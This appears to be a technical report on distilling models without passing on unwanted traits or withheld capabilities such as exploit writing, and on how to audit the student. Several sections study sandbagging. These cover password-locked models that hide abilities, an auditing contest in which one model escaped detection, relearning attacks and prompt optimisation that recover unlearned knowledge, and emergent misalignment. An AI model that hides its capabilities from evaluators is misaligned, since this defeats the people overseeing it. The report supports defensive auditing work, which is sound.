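An inoculated model can still give misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt is present, and this matters more in distillation than in some other kinds of training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they tested it afterwards with the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training text, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. In sequence distillation, another model always writes the training text. Including reasoning traces also reduced the misalignment, but full traces can pass on more of the skills that a developer wants to withhold.

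### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts inside the network. The researchers find a direction *u* that stands for an unwanted concept and remove it from the model's internal activity *h* while training:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

where *u* has length 1. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the new *h* is (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by turning up a direction that is always zero, so it has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction.

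Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and balanced task performance and alignment better than early stopping did. But for every new model, someone has to train a sparse autoencoder and interpret its directions by hand.

The "evil" direction in the table above does the reverse. The researchers add it during training, so that training doesn't need to build it into the weights, and remove it afterwards. It gave the lowest misalignment of any remedy but did badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's mathematics score from 66% to 91%, but with the direction added at the same strength, the score fell to 38%.

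### Keeping the mathematics and losing the owl

Most of these studies train models on data that is bad in itself. A developer distilling a model more often has useful data from a teacher with an unwanted trait. Prasanna and colleagues use the term "Distillation for Capabilities" for the attempt to keep what is useful in that data without passing on the trait.

The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a system prompt that gave it a preference for owls, wolves or elephants. The student was Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger but weaker at mathematics. It trained on the teacher's answers to competition problems (40%) and everyday requests (60%), after a filter removed anything related to the animal. The everyday requests were necessary because training on mathematics alone passed on little of the preference.

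Ordinary distillation raised the student's mathematics score from 40% to 76.5%. About 15% of that gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format. With more lenient grading, the score rose from 46% to 77%. This closed about 57% of the gap with the teacher, counting the teacher's score as 100% because the test contained only problems it had solved. But the student also picked up the teacher's animal preference, naming that animal 34% of the time instead of 1%.

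| Change to the training | Names the animal (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 16,000 examples, once each | 34 | 77 |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2 | About the same |
| Student rewords the prompts | 22 | 78 |
| Student rewords the answers in pieces | 11 | 73 |
| Student rewords whole answers | 5 | 53 |

Repeating a smaller set of examples worked best. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern that carries the preference, but they are unsure of the mechanism. Inoculation also kept the gain in mathematics, but it worked well only when the instruction named the right animal. An instruction to love animals in general did much less, so a developer would have to know which trait to expect.

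Replacing 5 to 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own reduced the student's mathematical ability along with the preference. Mixing looked better in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, perhaps because they added ordinary data without removing any of the data that taught the task.

An animal preference is a weak proxy for misalignment. The test requires only a one-word answer, and the student may say "owl" because training has made that word more likely, without changing what the student favours. A disposition to deceive people would have to affect many kinds of decision, and it might pass to the student differently. The preference is an even weaker proxy for a withheld capability, because a student can lose it and keep all of its mathematical ability, whereas the ability to write exploits is much harder to separate from the ability to patch vulnerabilities.

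### Would any of this withhold a capability?

These experiments only tried to withhold traits, while keeping capabilities. After inoculation, for example, GPT-4.1 no longer answered in Spanish by default, but it had known Spanish before the experiment and presumably still did. Tan and colleagues distinguish their method from unlearning. A student inoculated against exploit writing might not offer exploits, but a prompt resembling the one from its training could elicit them, and the student would then fail even the weaker standard.

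Training repeatedly on fewer examples did the most to prevent a preference for owls from being passed on, but it might also help capabilities spread. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, it helped the gains from mathematics problems spread to programming and science.

The penalty for change is more promising because it stopped a student from learning a new skill, although Kaczér and colleagues counted that as a fault. A developer could apply it only to requests for exploits, to keep the student's answers close to what they were before distillation. This would work only if the student could not already write exploits. The penalty would also control only the student's answers to those requests, and Lee and colleagues showed that a student can give the right outputs while the capability remains latent.

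Entanglement would be a problem for concept ablation. A model can easily write code without hostility, but its direction for exploits probably overlaps with its direction for finding flaws, which it needs for patching. The closest methods that researchers have tried on capabilities act during pre-training, such as the suppression steps of Glarou and Jaggi and the removable weights of Shilov and colleagues.

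For the hospital, adding selected ordinary data is an easy way to guard against a student that turns hostile. If a training example has to contain vulnerable code, the request should include the reason. To find out whether any of these remedies also limits exploit writing, the developer would have to train students with and without it and compare the share of the gap they close on the withheld set.

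## Testing the student for what should be absent

A low score on exploit tasks may mean that the student can't write exploits. It may also mean that the testers used poor prompts, that the student ran out of tokens, that distillation disturbed the student's reasoning, or that the student has the skill but doesn't show it. An audit has to distinguish between these explanations, and most of the work goes into ruling out the last three.

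### Step 1: write down the tests before training

The scope already contains thresholds. Before training, the developer should add everything else that testers could adjust after seeing the results: the tasks, the rule for choosing prompts, the number of attempts, the tools, the token budget and the learning rates for the relearning test. The distillation prompts should not include any of the test tasks.

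One sensible way to handle uncertainty is to be stricter about withheld skills than kept ones. The top of the 95% confidence interval must be below the limit on the withheld set, while the estimate only has to reach the threshold on the kept set, where a mistake just leaves the hospital with a weaker assistant.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set rules like these for a contest at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One team built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and another tried to find those models. A model qualified as hiding an ability only if the password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points and the increase was significant on McNemar's test with 100 samples.

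McNemar's test suits an audit because it compares two models on the same tasks. It ignores the tasks that both solve or both fail. Suppose that after distillation the student solves 14 exploit tasks that it failed before, and fails 4 that it solved before. On 100 tasks that is a gain of 10 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If the student instead gains 20 tasks and loses 10, the gain is still 10 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

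### Step 2: score four models

The four models are the student before distillation, the student after it, the teacher and a control student. The control starts from the same model as the student and trains on the same number of tokens of the teacher's answers, but its prompts are unrelated to security. All four attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
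| Teacher minus student before | The gap that distillation could close |
| Student after minus student before | The whole change |
| Control minus student before | The change that any distillation from this teacher causes, such as longer reasoning or a new answer format |
| Student after minus control | The change due to the security data |

The control may also improve at exploits, just as general chat prompts raised mathematics scores in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. The control's improvement doesn't make the student safer. The decision to release the student depends on the student's own score, and the control only helps the developer work out what to change.

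### Step 3: try hard to get the withheld skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might still bring it out.

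Testers should therefore write many prompts, pick those that work best on practice tasks and use them on the real ones. Wording matters even when nobody is trying to trick the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Thaker and colleagues in which harmless changes to the questions greatly changed how successful unlearning looked.

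The answer format can matter as much. Feng and colleagues put an optimised string of tokens before biology questions from WMDP to recover unlearned knowledge. The model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four option letters, and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. The best test for an exploit is whether it works against a copy of the vulnerable program on an isolated machine.

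Testers should also give the student the tools an attacker would have, such as a compiler, a debugger and a way to run its code and read the errors. They should raise the token budget until the score stops rising, because a small budget can reverse the ranking of two students, as it did in OpenAI's comparison of full traces with summaries. They should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because a refusal is not evidence that the student can't do the task.

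Someone who can check whether an exploit works needs only one success. A student that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The audit should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once in, say, 100 attempts.

A student that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. If it fails 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because a student with that rate would fail 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a 1% success rate, an attacker who let the student try 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 300 attempts should also cover 300 different tasks, because ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide little evidence about other tasks.

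A small test set can't rule out a small gain. Testers need roughly 1,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 14% success rate from a 10% one. They need fewer if the two models mostly solve the same tasks.

### Low scores that come from damage

Distillation can lower a student's scores without removing any ability. Researchers have trained students from several model families on other models' answers to everyday requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions. Some did much worse on mathematics that needs long reasoning, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics. A weak teacher doesn't fully explain the drop, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

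The likely cause is that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Briefly training the student on its own pre-distillation answers to ordinary chat requests usually restored most of the lost performance. Starting its answers with a few lines of its old text also helped. In another test, students trained on a mixture of examples, with one system-prompt label for those in the foreign style and another for the rest. They did badly under the first label but normally under the second, so distillation had not removed the ability.

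In the hospital case, a student could therefore score 5 on exploit tasks just because it now reasons like its teacher. Anyone with the weights could undo that with little effort. So the developer should save a few hundred of the student's ordinary answers before distillation, train a copy of the finished student on them, and repeat the exploit test. The saved answers contain no exploits, so they can teach the copy little about writing them. If the score returns to its level before distillation, distillation had only hidden the old ability. If it rises above that level, the student has probably gained exploit skill from distillation as well.

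A second kind of damage affects reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on chemistry answers that had explanations but no separate reasoning traces. They counted how often each model still wrote a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty and separable from the answer. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces altogether, while their accuracy kept rising, to between 50 and 57%.

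Outside chemistry, the loss of traces could lower the score. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B ended with valid traces in 60% of its answers and an overall accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy was 98% on answers with valid traces, which implies about 53% on the rest. An auditor who saw only the 80% might conclude that the model had become worse at mathematics, when the main change was that it often answered without reasoning first. The 98% may slightly overstate the model's ability, since it may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier problems.

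Including reasoning traces in the distillation data doesn't reliably prevent this. When Twist and colleagues added traces written by GPT-5-mini, three of the models kept reasoning well on school mathematics, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces for only 22% of the problems. Most of its failures were traces that broke off, usually before the token limit.

For every test, an audit should therefore report the share of answers with a valid trace and the accuracy among those answers. If that share has dropped, testers should repeat the withheld set with a prompt that opens the reasoning section for the student and includes a few of its old traces as examples.

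### Step 4: run relearning tests

The result of a relearning test depends heavily on the training settings, so testers should try several learning rates and take the best score at each point, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* did. They should choose the rates separately for each model, since a poorly chosen rate can make a model look resistant when it isn't. For each model, Rathi and Radford picked the rate at which it caught up with the unfiltered model in the fewest steps.

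A model's initial test score is a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn the missing capability. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the unlearned model started with a substantially higher (worse) loss on medical text than the filtered models, yet it relearned the fastest.

Testers should give the same training to the student from before distillation, the student from after it and, if one exists, a filtered-data baseline. Including the control student is also useful. Testers should also track a skill that was not withheld, to check that any advantage is specific to the withheld one. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned two protein models on the same mixed data, one of which had earlier been trained on data filtered to remove viral proteins. The unfiltered model ended 0.063 ahead on viral proteins, with a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.097, but only 0.010 ahead on non-viral proteins, with an interval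 that included zero.

Rosati and colleagues describe a low-compute addition to the attack. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention depends on the product of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. An attacker can multiply all the query weights by 8 and divide all the key weights by 8. The products stay the same, so the model behaves exactly as before. But plain gradient descent now, in effect, changes the key weights 64 times as fast and the query weights 64 times as slowly.

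They tried this rescaling on the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues. After 293 updates, the model answered 54.0% of unseen questions about biological threats correctly, compared with 45.3% without the rescaling and 60.0% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no data, so a relearning test that omits it is weaker than it needs to be. Testers who use another optimiser will have to find out which scales help.

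### How well fine-tuning finds a hidden ability

Nobody knows for certain what a distilled student can do, so it is hard to tell whether an audit has missed something. Password-locked models avoid this problem because their builders know which abilities they have hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

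Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Examples from one part of the locked subject usually unlocked the rest, and sometimes unlocked subjects locked with a different password. Small models needed two to four times as many examples if they had learned the lock from the start of training rather than in later fine-tuning.

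Fine-tuning failed in three situations that an auditor may well meet:

- The demonstrations were poor. With solutions written by Llama-7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its real ability. An auditor who can't obtain good exploits may therefore underestimate the student.
- There were no demonstrations, only a way to check answers, and the model started out too weak. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability, but it did worse on mathematics because the model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce.
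- The training examples came from a subject that the lock didn't cover.

In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the second team had to classify five models as honest or hiding an ability. It got one right using transcripts, prompts and internal measurements, and two when it could also train the models.

Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability in both dishonest models, but the team couldn't use this method on every task. One model, Cedar, hid its ability broadly, and training it on almost any task brought out its ability on the others. The other, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score, and the team ran out of time to set up training for tasks with tools, so they judged it honest. Later analysis found that one demonstration of a hacking task would have raised the score by about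 35 points. An audit of the hospital's student should therefore include training on exploit tasks themselves, even though they are the hardest to set up.

Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but no model improved on the tests, and most scores got worse. A student that attempts every exploit and fails could still have the skill.

Cedar is also the model most like a distilled student. The first team had trained it to match the output probabilities of a weaker model, and neither the prompts nor the transcripts revealed this. Logit distillation from an unlearned teacher is much like this training when the student already has the skill.

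These models may still be easier to unlock than a real student. Their builders trained them to perform the hidden task well, so they already have the whole skill and a simple trigger is enough to bring it out. A student that has learned patching may have most of the skills needed to write exploits but never have combined them, and one demonstration may not be enough to make it do so.

Another method needs no training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that replacing a few internal signals with those of an honest reference model recovered hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did. Finding a reference known to be honest is difficult. The student before distillation is an obvious candidate, but it would probably help only if it could already do the task.

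### When the test teaches the skill

Relearning can also raise a false alarm, because you can't tell from the final score whether the training uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. In the contest, training on just one demonstration raised an honest model's score on graduate-level science by 10 points, and the team wrongly continued to suspect the model. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration showed how to beat it.

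For facts, there is a neat way to avoid reteaching. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide the withheld facts into two groups that can't be guessed from each other. They train on the first group and test on the second. Learning the dates of some events can't teach a model whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, so if it gets that right after training, it must have had the date already. They measure

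recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the second group after training) / (original model's accuracy on the second group after the same training)

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, training on 628 facts gave recovery rates of at least 88% with every unlearning method tested. Facts learned in a short extra round of training seemed easier to remove. An auditor who plants a few invented facts in a student and then checks whether they are gone may therefore get too favourable a result.

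The hospital's developer could check whether the student knows details of known flaws by training it on half of them and testing it on the other half. This test doesn't work for the skill of writing exploits, because practice on one exploit teaches something about the next. Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested skills when they made their version of WMDP for this reason.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) starts from the idea that a model that never had some content shouldn't recover it by training on unrelated, harmless text, whereas unlearned models tend to. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after. Training it on five examples from the material it was meant to keep raised its score to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can't teach that much biology, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge after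 unlearning.

But training and test questions may share patterns even when they cover different facts. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model was older than the dataset, so it couldn't have known any of the invented authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Prompts can also leak answers. The optimised strings contained 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so they could hold about 1,500 bits. That is enough to encode 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions, which takes about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues propose that every audit should state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test itself may put into the model.

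That budget is hard to measure for a skill, so the filtered-data baseline is the more practical safeguard. Without that baseline, the audit can show only whether distillation made relearning faster than it was before.

### Step 5: test skills nobody named

The scope lists only the skills that somebody thought of, and training on patches might also have made the hospital's student better at taking apart compiled programs, guessing passwords or writing convincing phishing messages. The developer should run a wide set of existing tests on all four models, starting with subjects where the teacher is far ahead of the original student and so has the most to pass on. It should then test subjects in which the student improves with longer reasoning, because distillation could bring out latent skill there even if the teacher has none.

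If a developer runs 40 tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about two will still look significant by chance. The Holm correction, which Maiwald and colleagues used, deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the smallest of 40 p-values is 0.002, it becomes 0.08. The correction also hides some real gains, so it is better to treat the largest changes as leads and retest each one on fresh tasks.

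### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The hospital's developer has distilled a student on log analysis and patching, using the scope set out earlier. Each test has 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Kept set | Exploit writing | Taking apart compiled programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Control student | 25 | 11 | 19 |
| Student after | 46 | 11 | 34 |
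| Teacher | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| Share of the gap closed | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

On the kept set, the student closed 26 points of the 40-point gap, or 0.65, which passes the threshold of 0.6. The margin is thin, since the interval from sampling error alone is about 0.56 to 0.74. On exploit writing, it closed 1 point of 40, and the interval for its score is about 9 to 13, below the limit of 14. The student writes valid traces as often as before, and a copy trained on 300 of its old answers still scores 11, so neither kind of damage explains the low score.

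The third test wasn't in the scope. The student gained 16 points on it and the control gained only 1, which means the security data caused the gain. Under the scope, a task that nobody anticipated counts as disputed, so the hospital's head of security has to rule on it before release.

Before the relearning test, the developer chose a target score of 30, halfway between the original student's score and the teacher's. The table gives the best exploit score at any of five learning rates, averaged over three runs.

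| Training examples | Student before | Control student | Student after | Filtered-data baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| 300 | 22 | 22 | 30 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 37 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 36 | 36 | 41 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 41 | 44 | 30 |

The student reaches a score of 30 after 300 examples, and the baseline reaches it after 10,000. The scope requires that the student need at least 5,000 examples, half the baseline's number, so the student fails. It needed between 250 and 400 examples in the separate runs, so luck doesn't explain the result.

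If the hospital runs the student on its own servers and nobody outside can fine-tune it, the student meets the weaker standard and can go into use once the head of security has ruled on the compiled programs. The developer shouldn't publish the weights. Different prompts wouldn't change that, because the original student needed only 1,000 examples and would have failed before distillation began. The security data then cut the number to 300. To publish a model, the developer would have to start from a student with much less latent exploit skill and repeat the whole audit.

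## Checking the records: data, lineage and terms of use

Even thorough tests cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include. An outside auditor can also examine how the developer made the student, including the training data, the teacher, the changes inside the model and the terms set by the teacher's owner. This evidence is useful for exposing a false account of the training, but much weaker for showing which capabilities the student gained.

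### Which records to keep

The developer should save these records as the work goes on, because it will be hard to reconstruct them later.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Teacher's exact version and system prompt | Run the same teacher on the withheld set to see how much skill it had to pass on |
| Every prompt, including those dropped | Look for requests outside the scope and count how many fall under each subject |
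| Filter settings and the answers the filter removed | Relabel a sample of kept and removed answers to estimate how much the filter missed |
| Whether the student trained on answers, summaries, full traces or probabilities | Work out what could have passed without appearing in the text |
| The student's base model, with a saved copy | Compute the share of the gap closed, trace the teacher and compare the model's internals before and after |
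| Training settings and the order of the data | Repeat the training and compare the results |

For on-policy distillation, the developer also has to log the student's text and the teacher's scores, or the auditor can read only the prompts.

The developer under audit supplies all these records. It can publish a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of the dataset before training, which makes later edits detectable but doesn't prove that the dataset was complete. A stronger check is to repeat the training from the saved base model and compare the two students' scores. If the original is much better at exploits than the repeat, the developer may have left something out of the records. A small omission could still go unnoticed, since two runs on the same data will also differ a little.

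### Why a clean search is weak evidence

If the auditor searches the hospital's dataset for exploits and finds none, it may still contain exploits that don't match the search terms. Reading a sample by hand can also miss many. If the auditor reads 300 of 100,000 answers and finds no exploit, about 1% of the answers, or 1,000, could still contain one. Even a few could matter, since Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a single good solution to bring out a hidden programming skill.

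A search that misses nothing and comes back clean can support the claim that the training data doesn't contain the withheld material, but it gives little evidence about what the student model learned. Student models have picked up preferences from sequences of nothing but numbers, and legitimate data about patching software contains many of the steps of an exploit.

### Tracing the teacher

An auditor may doubt that the developer used the teacher it declared. In *Who Taught You That?*, an early study of this problem, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a fixed list. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did copy their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

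Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the student

where the loss is the average per token. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.6 and 0.5. The student finds B's text easier to predict, but so did the earlier version. Training improved its predictions of A's text by 0.3 and of B's by only 0.1, so A is the likelier teacher.

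The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. Without the earlier version, the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. They also tested seven published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the method identified it from ten candidates every time. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to rank the right teacher first.

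The auditor needs the student's token probabilities, a suitable earlier version and answers from the candidates. Several things can defeat the method:

- When only DeepSeek-R1's final answers were available, without its reasoning traces, accuracy fell to zero. Many commercial teachers hide their traces.
- An unusual prompt format during distillation cut accuracy to 50%. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers raised it to 75%, which was three students out of four.
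- A poor choice of earlier version can ruin the result. For Llama students taught by GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 100% when the reference was an instruction-tuned model and zero when it was a base model.

Naming the best match is also easier than deciding whether any of the candidates was the student's teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues required the best match to lead by a set margin on two sets of prompts, and the test then detected 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test named no wrong models if they had used that teacher to set the margin. If they had not, it named a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. They did not test students with several teachers, or text that one model wrote and another reworded.

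The method still worked when the students had trained on mathematics and the auditor's prompts were about code. This makes it robust for finding the teacher, but it also means that even a correct match can't reveal which subject the teacher taught.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to showing what the student learned. It compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student each give to a sentence written by the distilled student, and attributes the sentence to the teacher if the teacher's probability is much higher. An auditor could apply this to the steps of an exploit, but the paper cautions that the original student may also have been able to write a sentence attributed to the teacher. The comparison can therefore suggest where an approach came from, but it can't establish that the skill was new.

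### Watermarks that survive training

A teacher's owner can make tracing easier by watermarking the teacher's text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding few words to choose between equally suitable words. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can test for it. The watermark does not identify the user, and it shows only that Claude probably had some part in the text. Code patches would carry less of it than prose, because a different token might break the program. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking was mainly for images and audio, so the auditor of a student taught by an OpenAI model may have no text watermark to look for.

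Students can inherit such marks. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarking schemes all carried over to distilled students, in a test that used the students' weights. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues developed a test that needs only the student's text.

1. The auditor chooses a subject and collects the student's answers to prompts about it.
2. The teacher answers other prompts on the subject 1,000 times over, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys.
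3. For each collection of answers, the auditor computes how a small separate model's weights would have to change to make those answers more probable.
4. The auditor removes the part of each change that unmarked models have in common, then ranks the keys by how closely the remainder matches the student's.

If the student never learned from marked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first. At that false alarm rate, the test caught 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier test caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the task.

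Diluting the marked text weakens the test. In the three-token setting, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training traces carried the mark, but it detected over 90% of students when three quarters did. Rewording the traces before training and further fine-tuning also weaken the test. After students with the one-token watermark had trained on other reasoning text, it detected 1% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test using the weights still detected 82%, but it also needed the original training traces, which an auditor will have only if the developer kept and shares them. Further reinforcement learning weakened both tests only slightly.

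Rewording can remove a mark based on word choice, so *Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in how the teacher interacts with users. The mark carried over to 63 students with a relative fidelity of 45 to 89%, depending on the model family. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that students also picked up a mark from a teacher that wrote no training text and only scored their answers.

Unlike teacher tracing, the test by Chang and colleagues gives some information about the subject a student was distilled on. They ran it on 100 student models distilled on mathematics, using prompts from five sources and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

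| Prompts | Students caught, one-token watermark (%) |
|---|---|
| Same mathematics collection as the training data | 100 |
| MATH, another mathematics collection | 74 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 14 |
| Code | 5 |
| Chat | 1 |

A hit on exploit prompts would therefore be a reason to suspect that the student had trained on exploits or something close to them. A miss would mean little, because students can improve at programming by training on mathematics, and according to this table the test would almost never detect that training from their code. The test finds the areas where the teacher's wording has left a pattern, but the training may have improved the student across a wider range.

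### Reading the subject from inside the model

An auditor who has the weights from before and after distillation can look directly for the subject of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this without the training data. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, average the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens, and translate this difference into words. They also add a magnified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model while it answers everyday prompts, which pushes its answers towards the subject of its training. A model trained on false facts about baking yielded words such as "culinary", and one trained on risky financial advice yielded "stocks" and "investments".

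The researchers gave these results to GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 test models and got most of the details right for 30%. With fifty questions but no access to the internals, those figures fell to 39% and 1%. Without asking any questions, GPT-5 found that one model, trained only on number sequences, had acquired a preference for cats. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a base model from before its ordinary chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact model that was fine-tuned.

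But the test models had each trained on one narrow subject. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name even the subject. Even a tenth as much weakened the signal considerably. Broad chat training left little or no trace. This is a problem for the hospital, because adding ordinary data is also a good way to guard against emergent misalignment.

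I doubt the method would reveal a small unlisted domain. If 2% of the hospital's examples were about phishing and the rest about logs and patches, the average difference would probably yield words about logs and patches. An auditor who finds "password" or "victim" near the top of the list should ask the developer why, but the tests are still needed when nothing on the list looks suspicious. The method can show what the training was about, but not whether the student became good at it.

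### What the terms allow

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation by who gave permission, not by subject, although it mentions adapting models to specialised fields such as life sciences as a legitimate use.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to train models intended as alternatives or substitutes for its own. Customers also may not use an OpenAI model to score another model's attempts or filter its training data, or prepare such material for others to train on. One reason OpenAI gives is that training on outputs can pass on capabilities without the safeguards. This wording does not exempt models with a narrow subject, so a hospital assistant that only reads logs might still count as a substitute if the hospital would otherwise pay for an OpenAI model.

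The exceptions aren't defined by subject either. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets customers train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute them. It also lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. CNAS notes that OpenAI and some other companies offer distillation tools to business customers. The usage policies also allow case-by-case exceptions for a particular partner, use and set of conditions.

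None of these terms permits distillation in one domain while forbidding it in another. But the services agreement gives a customer's order form priority over the general policies, so the two sides could privately agree in that form on the domains in which distillation is allowed.

### How a licensor could show a breach

Suppose such a contract lets the hospital's developer train on answers about logs and patches, but not on answers about exploits. The clause could restrict what the developer does or what the student model can do, and checking compliance would require different evidence in each case.

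If the licence restricts the training data, the licensor can start with its own logs of the developer's requests. A request for an exploit isn't a breach in itself, because the developer may have wanted to test a server and never trained on the answer. The licensor has to show that the student was trained on the answer, using the developer's records or a watermark. It could watermark exploit answers with a separate key, so that detecting this key in the student would suggest training on forbidden data. This method would need testing first, because watermarks are weak in code and a few exploits in a large dataset would make up far less than the 10% at which detection failed. If the developer used the teacher only to filter data, the student may carry no trace of it, and the licensor would have to rely on the records.

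If the clause restricts the student's capabilities, the licensor has to show that the student's exploit score crossed an agreed limit. To show that the security data caused this, the licensor also needs the scores of the original student and a control student. Even then, the developer may have broken this clause unknowingly while using only answers that the first kind of clause permits.

A workable contract would contain both, along with the tests, the limits, the records to keep and the licensor's right to inspect them. It should also cover what happens if the licensee accidentally trains a student that exceeds the limits. In that case, withdrawing the model seems fairer than awarding damages for misuse.

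### What an auditor can sign

An auditor of the hospital's student could honestly sign the following statement. The details are invented and continue the earlier example.

> We examined the student whose file hash appears in the annex. The developer gave us the student's base model, the teacher's version, all the prompts and answers it says it used, and the training settings. We repeated the training from these records and obtained similar scores. Teacher tracing ranked the declared teacher first among ten candidates. We read 300 of the answers and found no exploits. On 1,000 exploit tasks, with the prompts, tools and token budget in the annex, the student scored 11% (95% interval 9 to 13), compared with 10% before distillation. After training on 300 exploit examples it scored 30%, a level the filtered-data baseline reached only after 10,000 examples. The student also improved by 16 points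 at taking apart compiled programs, a skill the scope does not mention. It meets the scope's limit on exploit writing for use on the hospital's own servers, where outsiders cannot fine-tune it, but it does not meet the scope's conditions for publishing the weights. The head of security must rule on the skill with compiled programs before the student is used at all. Better prompts or training methods might bring out more skill than we found.

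The same auditor could not sign this one:

> The developer trained this model only on defensive security data from an approved teacher. None of the teacher's offensive skill passed to it, and it cannot write exploits.

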